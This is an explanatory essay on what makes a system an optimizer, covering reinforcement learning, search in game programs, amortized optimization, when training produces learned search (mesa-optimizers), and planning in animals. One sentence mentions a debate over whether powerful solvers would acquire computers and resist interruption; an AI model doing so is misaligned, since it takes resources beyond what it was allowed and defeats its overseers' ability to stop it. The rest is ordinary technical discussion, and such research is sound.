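The table applies the main definitions to five systems. Flint gave verdicts on the bottle cap, the tree and the classifier (his example was a network that identifies faces), and Demski gave verdicts on all but the classifier. Many of the other entries come from applying a definition to a system that its author did not discuss.

| Test | Bottle cap | Thermostat | Tree | Frozen image classifier | Chess engine |
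|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search (Hubinger and colleagues) | No | No | No | Generally no | Yes |
| Bits, if no mechanical description is better (Yudkowsky) | No | Borderline | Probably yes | Probably yes | Yes |
| Recovery towards a small target (Flint) | No | Yes, with its room | Yes | No | Yes, against weaker opponents |
| Selection or control (Demski) | Neither | Control | Control | Neither | Control, with selection inside |
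| Solving or steering (Skalse) | Neither | Steering | Steering | Neither | Both, within the game |
| Map or territory (Wentworth) | Neither | Territory | Territory | Neither | Map |
| Best prediction (Orseau and colleagues) | Device | Borderline | Probably agent | Probably agent | Agent |

The disagreement about whether a tree is an optimizer is mostly verbal. People on both sides can expect the tree to regrow after losing a branch, and neither side has to think that it compares possible shapes. The disagreements about the thermostat and about whether the liver or the whole person earns the money are also mostly verbal.

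The classifier is different because calling it an agent can lead to a wrong prediction. Picking the right label out of 1,000 amounts to about 10 bits, and "it tries to give the right label" is much shorter than a list of weights. But the network that seemed to detect pneumonia had learned to recognize hospitals. Someone who thought it was trying to give the right diagnosis would expect it to keep working at a new hospital, while someone who knew how it worked would not.

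Skalse and Bostrom also disagree about whether more powerful solvers will start to acquire computers and resist interruption, and the answer doesn't depend on what the solvers are called. Hubinger's reply adds a prediction about training that researchers could check by examining a model at different stages.

The internal-search definition yields its own testable prediction. If a trained network searches, researchers should be able to find the objective it uses to rank options, change that objective, and see the network's choices change to match. For example, swapping the scores for a win and a loss in a chess engine would make it play to lose from the next move, just as swapping the predicted rewards redirected the two-action planning agent.

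## How do model-free and model-based agents differ at run time?

In reinforcement learning, a *model-free* agent learns directly from experience which actions earn reward, while a *model-based* agent also has a model that predicts what its actions will lead to. Training optimizes both kinds of agent. At run time, some agents compare possible futures before each action, but a model-based agent does not necessarily do this, because it may use its model only during training.

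### Learned values and learned policies

Q-learning is a standard model-free method. The agent stores a number Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s. This number estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action and then keeps choosing well. After each action, the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest stored value in the situation it has reached. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the agent corrects with each update. When there are too many situations for a table, a neural network estimates the values instead.

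A trained Q-learner takes the action with the highest stored value in its current situation. These values summarize past rewards, and the agent does not work out what would happen after each action. It does compare alternatives, so one could call this a very small search.

A *policy network* skips even that comparison and, like the two-action policy, outputs action probabilities directly.

### Planning with a model

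A model takes a situation and an action and predicts the next situation and the reward. An agent can use it to evaluate sequences of actions that it has never carried out. *Model-predictive control* does this in a loop:

1. Generate candidate sequences of actions, starting from the current situation.
2. Use the model to predict the total reward of each sequence.
3. Carry out the first action of the best sequence.
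4. Observe the result and start again.

Go and chess have far too many possible sequences of moves to try them all, so programs for these games often use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which concentrates on the promising ones. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes the version in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network outputs a probability for each move, called the *prior*, and an estimate of who will win. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the estimate of who will win to the running average for every move on the path. After many simulations, the program favours the move it tried most often from the current position.

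At each point in a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers, the average result so far and an exploration bonus. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the bonus as

bonus = 1.5 × prior × √(visits to the position) ÷ (1 + visits to the move)

Suppose move A has a prior of 0.8, 15 visits and an average result of 0.1, while move B has a prior of 0.2, one visit and an average of 0.3. The position has had 16 visits. A's bonus is 0.3 and B's is 0.6. Adding each bonus to the move's average gives 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B, so the next simulation tries B. The search can therefore overturn the network's first choice. A move that wins a pawn may have a high prior, but its average falls once the simulations reach a dangerous reply.

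### When a reward disappears

Suppose an agent can go left for a reward of 10 or right for a reward of 5, and the reward on the left then drops to 0. If someone corrects a planner's model to reflect the change, the planner compares 0 with 5 at its next choice and goes right. A Q-learner has no model to correct, so it goes left again. With a learning rate of 0.5, its first visit after the change cuts its estimate for left from 10 to 5, which ties with right. A second visit cuts the estimate to 2.5, and from then on the agent goes right.

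This example overstates the planner's advantage. Someone could just as easily overwrite the Q-learner's stored value, and a planner that had to learn about the change from experience would adapt no faster than the Q-learner if it corrected its reward prediction at the same rate.

The difference is more fundamental when the reward is further away. Suppose that going left now leads to a room with a lever, and that pulling the lever used to pay 10 but now pays nothing. With the same learning rate and no discounting, the Q-learner's values change as follows:

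| Disappointing visits | Value of pulling the lever | Value of going left at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 3.13 |

The first visit doesn't change the value of going left, because when the agent enters the room it still has a value of 10 stored for the lever. Going right looks better only after four visits. A planner that learned about the lever at the same rate would switch after two, because it recalculates the value of going left each time from its current prediction about the lever. In a long maze, one corrected prediction can change a planner's choices everywhere, while a Q-learner has to correct the value of every square along the route.

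A policy network trained by the simplest policy gradient could do worse than either, because a reward of 0 leaves the policy unchanged. The agent keeps going left until it happens to try right. Practical methods usually subtract the expected reward from the actual one, so an action that earns less than expected becomes less likely.

### Training with a model and acting without one

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) distinguishes *decision-time planning*, which uses a model to select actions, from *background planning*, which uses it to improve a policy. Dyna, an early method devised by Richard Sutton, is a classic case of background planning. The agent learns a model, generates simulated experience with it, and applies a model-free method such as Q-learning to that experience. If someone corrects the lever's payoff in a Dyna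 agent's model, the agent can make the four disappointing visits in simulation, but it still goes left until it has made them.

Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the same idea with neural networks. It learns a model that compresses its observations into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. It then trains a policy network on sequences of states that the model predicts. When Dreamer acts, part of the model still tracks the current state, but the policy network picks the action without looking ahead.

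Unlike model-free agents, AlphaZero and MuZero search at every move. AlphaZero extends AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, and uses the rules of each game as its model. MuZero learns its model, which predicts only the rewards, values and likely actions that the search needs. Both also use search in training, which adjusts the network's move probabilities to match the search results. The stronger network then guides the next searches.

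| System | Source of the model | Role of the model in training | Looks ahead when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner or policy network | None | None | No |
| Dyna | Learned | Simulated experience | No |
| Dreamer | Learned | Imagined sequences for the policy | No |
| AlphaZero | Rules of the game | Search results to imitate | Yes |
| MuZero | Learned | Search results to imitate | Yes |

To find out where MuZero's search matters, Hamrick and colleagues switched it off in different places. They tested the variants on eight tasks, including two Atari games, simulated robots, the puzzle game Sokoban and Go on a small board. On their scale, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of the full system:

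| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions in training | 66.7% |
| Computing what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Search after training made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. So an agent can gain much of its skill from search during training, even if it doesn't search when it acts.

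A planner's flexibility also depends on its model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that MuZero's model becomes less accurate for behaviour unlike the behaviour it learned from. Without the policy's guidance, search with the learned model failed completely in a lunar landing task and in the Atari game Breakout. Hamrick and colleagues found that even with a perfect simulator, a search that tried all actions evenly did much worse than the policy alone, because the value estimates were unreliable for actions the policy would rarely take. A planner like MuZero may therefore adapt quickly to changes in familiar situations but choose badly when a plan leads to unfamiliar ones.

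### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge offered a more general distinction in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at an AI safety company. *Direct optimization* solves each new problem by computation when it arises. For a problem x and a loss L that scores candidate answers y, it finds

y* = argmin over y of L(x, y)

*Amortized optimization* learns a function f from problems to answers, with adjustable parameters φ. Training looks for the parameters that give the best answers on average over many problems:

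φ* = argmin over φ of the average of L(x, f(x; φ))

After training, the answer to a new problem is f(x; φ*). In the version that Millidge describes, the training data contain solutions, and the loss measures how far the function's answers are from them. In accounting, to amortize a cost is to spread it over time. Here, the large amount of computation used in training is spread over many answers that each take little computation.

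Direct optimization varies the answer at run time, while amortized optimization varies the parameters before use. For example, Flint's program found the square root of 2 by gradient descent, which takes hundreds of small steps, and it can find other roots if the number in its objective is changed. An amortized version could fit a straight line to the known roots of 1, 4 and 9. The best line is y = 0.245x + 0.857, so each answer takes one multiplication and one addition. The line gives 1.84 instead of 2 for the root of 4, and 25.3 instead of 10 for the root of 100, which is far outside the examples.

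The loss in quality from using the learned function is the *amortization gap*:

gap = L(x, f(x; φ*)) − min over y of L(x, y) ≥ 0

*Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to policy networks. In each situation, some setting of the action probabilities would score best on the agent's objective. A policy network estimates that setting in one pass, and its estimate usually scores a little worse. In the paper's simulated robots, this gap had only a minor effect on final performance, but it made the agents worse at collecting useful experience during training. Like the frozen two-action policy, a policy network cannot adapt to a change in the objective without further training.

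Marino and colleagues therefore built a network that proposes a setting, then revises it several times before acting, using the slope of the objective at each proposal. It did better than a one-pass network on standard control tasks and could work with a value estimate it had not trained with. But it was also better at finding actions whose value was overestimated, so the researchers had to make the estimates more pessimistic to keep training stable.

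Millidge associates amortized optimization with model-free methods and direct optimization with model-based ones. This is only approximate, since Dreamer has a model but acts through an amortized policy. AlphaZero combines both approaches. Its network quickly produces candidate moves and estimates of the result, and its search uses more computation to improve them. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a similar hybrid that relies mainly on amortization because it takes much less computation, though he says he is highly uncertain.

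### How much strength search adds

The effect of search is easy to measure in board games, because the same network can play with and without it. Results usually appear as Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means the stronger player should win about 75% of the time.

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move, and 3,055 when it played its network's highest-probability move without searching. The gap of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version that searched. That figure is an extrapolation, but search clearly made the program much stronger. Even without search, the network was rated within 90 points of the searching program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

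Braun measured how strength grows with the amount of search. A small chess network, which had trained for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, played against versions of the chess engine Stockfish with limited search:

| Simulations per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The weights were the same in every row, so the whole gain of almost 1,600 points came from computation at run time. The first 100 simulations contributed half of it, and each further tenfold increase added less than the one before.

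### Networks that imitate a search

A network can also learn to predict the results of another program's search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to evaluate positions from 10 million human games, producing 15 billion examples that each contain a position, a legal move and Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. They trained networks of up to 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the move with the highest score, much as a Q-learner does, without searching through future moves.

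The largest network had a rating of 2,299 in a tournament between programs, against 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that produced its training data. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles. Memorization cannot explain these results, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a network's weights can capture much of a search's result, but that a perfect copy is not yet possible.

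They also measured two programs that learned by self-play, AlphaZero and its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero:

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Later networks have needed much less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on games in which Leela searched before each move. With one forward pass per move, the network reached a rating of 2,374, on a scale that fixed Ruoss's largest network at 2,299, and used less than a fiftieth of that network's computation. When it scored the position after each legal move instead, it reached 2,466.

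The popular description of such networks as grandmasters calls for some caution. Ruoss's largest network was rated 2,895 in fast online games against people, nearly 600 points higher than against programs. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that online ratings are much higher than ordinary tournament ratings, and that none of these networks has played the slower games that could settle whether they are grandmasters.

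They also argue that imitating a search is the wrong training for a player that will not search. A move may be best only for someone who can calculate the exact follow-up. The network also reaches positions that a searching player would have avoided, so its training examples do not prepare it for them. Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained the Chessformer network further on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at them but lost about 260 rating points in games.

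These experiments don't show what happens inside the networks. A network that plays in a single pass might still have learned to look ahead within that pass. Researchers have found signs of this in some model-free agents and chess networks.

### Planning and habit in people

Psychologists have long distinguished goal-directed actions from habits. The classic test is *outcome devaluation*, which resembles the example of the disappearing reward. An animal learns to press two levers for two different foods. Experimenters then remove the levers and pair one of the foods with illness. When the levers are returned but no longer deliver food, a planner should avoid the lever for the food paired with illness, while a model-free learner should press both as before. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) reports that animals respond to the devaluation early in training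 but may not after long training.

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan described the brain as having a model-based system, which uses experience flexibly, and a model-free system, which is simple to compute. They proposed that the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain at the time.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues then designed the *two-step task* to detect both systems in people (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). A participant first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to state a 70% of the time and to state b otherwise, and option B does the reverse. In either state, the participant makes a second choice that may win money, and the odds of winning drift slowly over the task.

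Trials with a rare transition show the difference. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in state b and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A led to a reward, while a planner becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to state b. If the win raises the value of state b by 0.2, the planner's value for A rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and its value for B by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

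The 17 participants, who did about 200 trials each, showed both patterns. In the model that fitted their choices best, the median weight was 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based ones. Brain scans made it less clear that the two systems are separate. Activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had associated with model-free learning, reflected both kinds of value, in proportions that matched each person's choices.

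Later work has raised doubts about what the task measures. Akam and colleagues simulated it and found that planning gave no advantage. A planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%. In a simplified version with more predictable transitions and larger differences in the odds of winning, the planner won on 64.9% and the learner on 59.4%.

Some model-free strategies look like planning. One treats the last trial as a cue and learns rules such as "after a win in state b, choose B". Its choices resemble a planner's on the usual tests, but it applies stored rules without working out where an option leads. People or animals could learn such rules through long practice.

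Conversely, someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can look like a mixture of planner and habit learner. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) gave participants more detailed instructions, and the participants' choices became mainly model-based, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. The 61% in the original study may therefore partly reflect confusion about the rules.

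The two-step task can also miss planning that other tests detect. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025), neither patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage nor the comparison groups showed model-based planning on a two-step task. In a more demanding game of four-in-a-row, the same patients looked less far ahead than the comparison groups. There is good evidence that people can plan, but the two-step task is a weak guide to how much of the rest of their behaviour comes from model-free learning.

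## When does training produce a model that searches?

Gradient descent produces a model that searches only if search improves the score on the training examples and small changes to the weights can lead to it. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues set out the likely conditions as hypotheses about systems more advanced than those of the time. Later theory and experiments have tested several of these hypotheses.

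### A toy model

The main argument in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is about when optimization takes place. Finding a good action requires some amount of optimization, which the paper measures in bits, as Yudkowsky did. Training can do this work in advance by tuning the policy, or the model can do it at run time by searching.

Suppose that training supplies P bits in total and that the model will face N situations, each needing a completely different policy. Training then has to divide its tuning N ways, whereas an ability to search helps in every situation. If training must spend f(x) bits to produce a model that does x bits of optimization at run time, each situation receives

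(P − f(x)) / N + x

The toy model assumes that training settles on the x that maximizes this total. Setting the slope to zero gives f′(x) = N. One more bit of search therefore raises the total as long as training uses fewer than N bits to produce it, since N bits of tuning would add only one bit to each situation.

To see the effect, take the invented values P = 1,000,000 and f(x) = 100x². The slope of f is 200x, so the best x is N/200:

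| Situations (N) | Best x | Training bits spent on search | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 100 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 505 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 250,000 | 125 | 100 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 50 |

Search adds almost nothing to the total with 200 situations and raises it by a quarter with 10,000. With 20,000, the whole training budget goes into search, so x cannot rise further.

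The best x is the same for any P large enough to reach it. Quadrupling the training on the same 10,000 situations would raise the total to 425 bits, but the model would still do only 50 of those bits at run time. Here the variety of the situations, rather than the amount of training, favours search.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggested that developers might avoid mesa-optimizers by building many narrow systems instead of one general one. In the toy model, if fifty specialized models each handle 200 of the 10,000 situations with a fiftieth of the training budget, each does one bit of search, but the total per situation falls from 125 bits to 100.5.

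### Two assumptions that carry the result

The first assumption, that tuning for one situation is useless in every other, does not hold for the chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues. The networks played well in unfamiliar positions, so tuning for one position must have helped in others. The relevant N is then much smaller than the number of positions. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague, because one can divide the same environment into situations at several levels of detail.

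The second assumption is that f does not depend on N. "Risks from Learned Optimization" justifies this on the grounds that a search algorithm looks much the same wherever it runs. But efficient searches usually rely on knowledge of the problem, such as which chess moves to ignore, and a more varied environment may require more of it. Suppose that f grows in proportion to N, so that f(x) = 0.5Nx². This matches the earlier f at N = 200, but now the best x is 1 for every N, and search never adds more than half a bit. Increasing N therefore no longer favours more search.

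So the toy model shows how variety could favour search, but not that it does. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call its simplifying assumptions questionable.

### Short programs and fast programs

Training may also produce search if it favours simple policies, because a search can replace a long list of answers. A route through a maze with 10,000 two-way junctions takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, to write down. A basic path-finding program can be shorter, and it also solves other mazes. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that a training process that strongly favoured short programs might produce a general maze-solver even if it trained on only one maze. This kind of compression wouldn't help a classifier trained on random noise, which has no structure to exploit.

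The forum post *inner search processes are not compute efficient* disputes that gradient descent prefers short programs in this sense. Human programmers often do, because their time costs more than the computer's. Bogosort is an extreme example of a short program that needs a lot of computation. It sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten different items. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a computation whose size is already fixed, so whatever part of it the network uses for search can't be used for something else.

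In the post's example, a network is limited to 50 steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each, or 5 billion in all. If scoring one candidate takes a million operations, the network can compare 5,000 candidates, which amounts to about 12 bits of search. Fifty bits of blind search would require about a quadrillion candidates. With x limited to 12, the toy model's total for 10,000 situations falls from 125 bits to about 111, and even that figure leaves out the tuned policy that the network could have run instead. A search guided by good heuristics needs far fewer candidates, but training has to supply the heuristics.

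Hubinger and colleagues also expected a penalty on computing time to work against search, because it would favor working out useful rules in advance, during training. They conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. But gradient descent does not optimize for such circuits. A forward pass through a given network takes about the same time whether it searches or not, so computation is strictly limited, but training does not reward using less than the limit.

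The forum post makes a good case against relying on compression, but it accepts that training might produce search in randomized mazes, where there are few shortcuts to learn. It also counts only comparing candidates as search, so a network could still learn to steer by feedback, as a thermostat does. John Wentworth replied that some heuristics work across many problems and that search is recursive, so a network could reuse the same machinery on smaller parts of a problem.

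Part of the disagreement is about degree. In the exchange *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, one participant noted that a network could run a few steps of gradient descent inside a forward pass. Another replied that five such steps would hardly make it "search-like", because most of the optimization would have gone into the starting point and the error signal.

### How far a fixed number of layers can look ahead

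A network that searches within one forward pass must finish in a fixed number of layers. Researchers often study this limit with graphs, which are sets of points (*nodes*) joined by links, because the length of a path determines how far ahead the network has to search. Most of this work uses *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, in which each layer can combine information from different parts of the input.

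If widely accepted but unproved conjectures hold, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can tell, for graphs of every size, whether a path connects two nodes. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers can do this if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input size. The paper's construction with d layers handles inputs of size up to 2^((d − 20)/2), which is about a million for 60 layers.

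A few layers can connect distant nodes because each layer can join paths that earlier layers have found. If the network has recorded that B is four steps from A and C is four steps from B, the next layer can record that C is within eight steps of A. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each layer can triple the distance. With L layers, it can correctly determine which nodes are connected in every graph whose connected nodes are at most 3^L steps apart. If its weights are non-negative, it must fail on some graph that has connected nodes 3^L + 1 steps apart.

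In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026), Ma and Sojoudi turn this into a procedure for choosing moves. They start with *depth-first search*, which follows one path until it reaches a dead end, then goes back and tries another branch. The network records each move so that it can check which nodes it has already visited. They prove that two layers are enough. A single layer would have to be much wider, because on graphs with many links its width must grow with the square of the number of nodes.

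With three or more layers, the network can also look ahead before each move. The first layer prepares a record of every link and the second collects each node's neighbours. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the distance covered, and the last one chooses a move. A network with k layers can therefore check whether a move leads to the target within

1 + 2^(k − 3)

steps, counting the move itself. This is 2 steps for three layers, 5 for five layers and 129 for ten. If no move qualifies, the network continues with ordinary depth-first search. The formula describes one workable design, so other designs may look further ahead.

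These results weaken the claim that a network with fixed depth can't do a useful search, but the tasks are easier than chess in one respect, because the input contains the whole graph. A chess network receives one position and would have to work out the others. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 810,000 possible sequences of four moves. A network would need room to represent many of the resulting positions at once, or good rules for ignoring most of them.

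### What gradient descent finds

Weights that implement search may exist without gradient descent ever finding them. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned algorithm *reachable* if a path of nearly continuous improvement leads to it. They suspected search might be hard to reach, because much of the algorithm may have to be in place before it improves the score at all.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested this with star-shaped graphs. Several branches of equal length lead out from a starting node, and the target is at the end of one of them. The network has to name the first node on the correct branch. Since all the branches look alike, it must trace the connection between the start and the target. Each network trained on branches of a single length and got credit only for the final answer, with no credit for a partly correct method.

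The networks first learned to name any neighbour of the starting node, which is no better than guessing among the branches. They then either learned the whole method or memorized the training graphs. A small eight-layer transformer succeeded on branches of up to three steps, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o on branches of up to five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven steps with examples in its prompt and its written reasoning turned off. Larger models handled many branches much better, but could handle only slightly longer ones. Size may help more with other kinds of planning, since *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that larger Qwen-3 models are better at preparing for a word they will write later.

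Models trained directly on branches of six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. Some models that had first learned the method on shorter branches did beat chance at those lengths. This is good evidence that training can fail to produce a search even when the model has the capacity to carry it out.

Including easier problems in training can help a model learn to search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on graphs that required one to 20 steps of look-ahead, in equal proportions, and removed cues that would have allowed shortcuts. The model learned to choose the next node almost perfectly in a single forward pass. When trained only on problems of up to 12 steps, it also solved those with 13 and 14, but not longer ones. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding weights did not fix this.

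Training can also favor a shortcut over search. Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to say which nodes in random 20-node graphs were connected. It was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but it failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains, even though no path in them exceeds the nine steps that two layers can handle. They attribute such failures to a shortcut that predicts a connection when both nodes have many links. Training graphs with paths too long for the network strengthen this shortcut, because the exact method cannot solve them. When they removed those graphs from the training data, transformers learned the exact method.

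More variety in training can favour a shortcut over search if the added situations require more look-ahead than the network's layers can perform. The toy model doesn't capture this, because in it more variety always favours search.

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that gradient descent can find depth-first search, but only in the two-layer network. They fix the first layer and part of the second, and train the rest on one small graph with its nodes relabelled in every possible way. The trained network works on any graph with the same number of nodes. The proof does not cover the deeper networks that look ahead exponentially far. The best evidence that training can produce a model that looks many steps ahead is still the experiment by Saparov and colleagues, which depended on carefully balanced data.

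### Memory between steps and built-in search

Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to favour search, because a model that can save intermediate results does not have to finish in one pass. When Xu and colleagues let networks write out each step from the target back to the start, the networks solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. But the training examples also showed every step of the method, and Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to this more detailed teaching. After they gradually removed the written steps, the small transformer could still solve two-branch problems of up to six steps in a single pass, twice the depth it had learned from final answers alone.

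Saparov and colleagues found that search was easier to learn and needed fewer layers when models wrote out intermediate steps, but even with this memory, the models still struggled with larger graphs.

Engineers can also build a search into the system, as they did in AlphaZero. Hubinger and colleagues thought this might reduce the benefit of learning another one. The toy model supports this idea only if extra optimization eventually stops being useful. With 10,000 situations, a built-in search that provides 30 bits raises the total from 125 to 155, but the best amount of learned search is still 50 bits. If the task requires only 120 bits, the built-in search and ordinary tuning already provide 130, so learned search adds no benefit.

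## What does evolution show about reflexes and planning?

Natural selection is a search process, like gradient descent, and it has produced both organisms that only react and organisms that plan. It varies genes and scores them by how well the organisms carrying them survive and reproduce. Like a loss function, this score depends on what an organism does, not on how it arrives at that behaviour. People therefore often use evolution as a guide to what training might produce.

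### Reacting without planning

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food without planning a route. It swims in a straight line for about a second, then tumbles and ends up facing a random direction. It uses its receptors to compare the current concentration of a nutrient with the concentration a few seconds earlier. While the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so it swims for longer in good directions and drifts towards the food. In Demski's terms, the cell is a controller, because it can test a direction only by swimming in it. Its behaviour still resembles a search, since it tries different directions and the change in concentration scores each one.

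Plants also respond to their surroundings without comparing alternatives. A shoot bends towards light because a growth hormone collects on its shaded side and makes the cells there lengthen more. A Venus flytrap usually closes only after two touches within about 20 seconds, which makes it less likely to close on something that isn't prey.

Insects are the usual example of behaviour that looks planned but is not. In one story, a female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, supposedly without end. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised the story, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines.

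*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) shows that the story is unreliable by tracing it to its origin. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that one wasp repeated the routine forty times. The popular version left out his report that wasps of the same species in another colony soon dragged the cricket straight in, some after only two or three trials.

Later tests were mixed too. Around 1900, the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp on three days, and it broke the routine after four, four and seven repetitions. In a 1985 study, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition may also be useful, since some wasps go inside to turn around, and Brockmann thought repositioning the prey stops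 it from getting stuck in the burrow.

Keijzer's evidence refutes the claim that these wasps are always rigid, but it does not show that they plan. A wasp could break the loop by learning from failure, without comparing possible actions in advance.

### Signs of looking ahead

*Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often reaches its prey by a detour that first leads away from it. In the 1990s, Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson let these spiders view a lure and two raised routes from a platform. Only one route led to the lure. To reach either route, the spiders had to climb down and lose sight of the lure, yet they usually chose the right one. They may have chosen it by following the routes' supports with their eyes, a search of the actual scene that would not require a mental map.

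Western scrub jays store food. In experiments that Caroline Raby and colleagues published in 2007, jays spent alternate mornings in two compartments and got breakfast in only one of them. When the researchers gave them pine nuts one evening, the jays hid more in the compartment without breakfast. They might have associated that compartment with hunger. In a second experiment, both compartments offered breakfast, but with different foods, and the birds tended to store in each the food it usually lacked. Hunger cannot easily explain this, though an inherited tendency to vary the food in each place might.

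At a difficult junction in a maze, a rat may pause and look back and forth, which psychologists call *vicarious trial and error*. Some cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, normally indicate where the rat is. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) describes recordings by Johnson and Redish in which the position indicated by these cells moved ahead of a paused rat, as if the animal were trying out a path. The recordings are consistent with a search through possible routes, but a rat could represent a route without scoring it against another.

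### Dennett's four kinds of creature

Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, arranged such abilities in a "Tower of Generate-and-Test". On every floor, something generates variants and something else selects among them:

| Creature | What varies | What scores the variants | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Genes | Survival and reproduction | Over generations |
| Skinnerian | Actions in the world | Inborn reinforcers | During life, after acting |
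| Popperian | Possible actions | An inner model of the environment | Before acting |
| Gregorian | Possible actions, including ones learned from others | An inner model enriched by words and tools | Before acting |

A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, repeats actions that worked, as a model-free learner does. This is useful as long as an early mistake does not kill it. A Popperian creature rejects bad actions before trying them, which, in the philosopher Karl Popper's words, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead." A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also uses knowledge that others have built into tools and language. Only Popperian and Gregorian creatures search internally before they act.

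Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, adds *Humean creatures*, which learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. Even the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can do this. In the survey of invertebrates he uses, the animals known to learn by trial and error are a subset of those known to learn predictions. This suggests that learning predictions comes first, as in a tower. But trial-and-error learning is so scattered across the animal kingdom that it probably evolved several times.

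The evidence for this order is tentative, because an animal may have an ability that no study has reported. The two kinds of learning are also hard to tell apart. An animal that repeats a rewarded action may have learned only that the experience of performing it predicts food.

### Adaptations outside their usual conditions

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximize fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped an organism's ancestors reproduce, and it can keep operating where it no longer helps.

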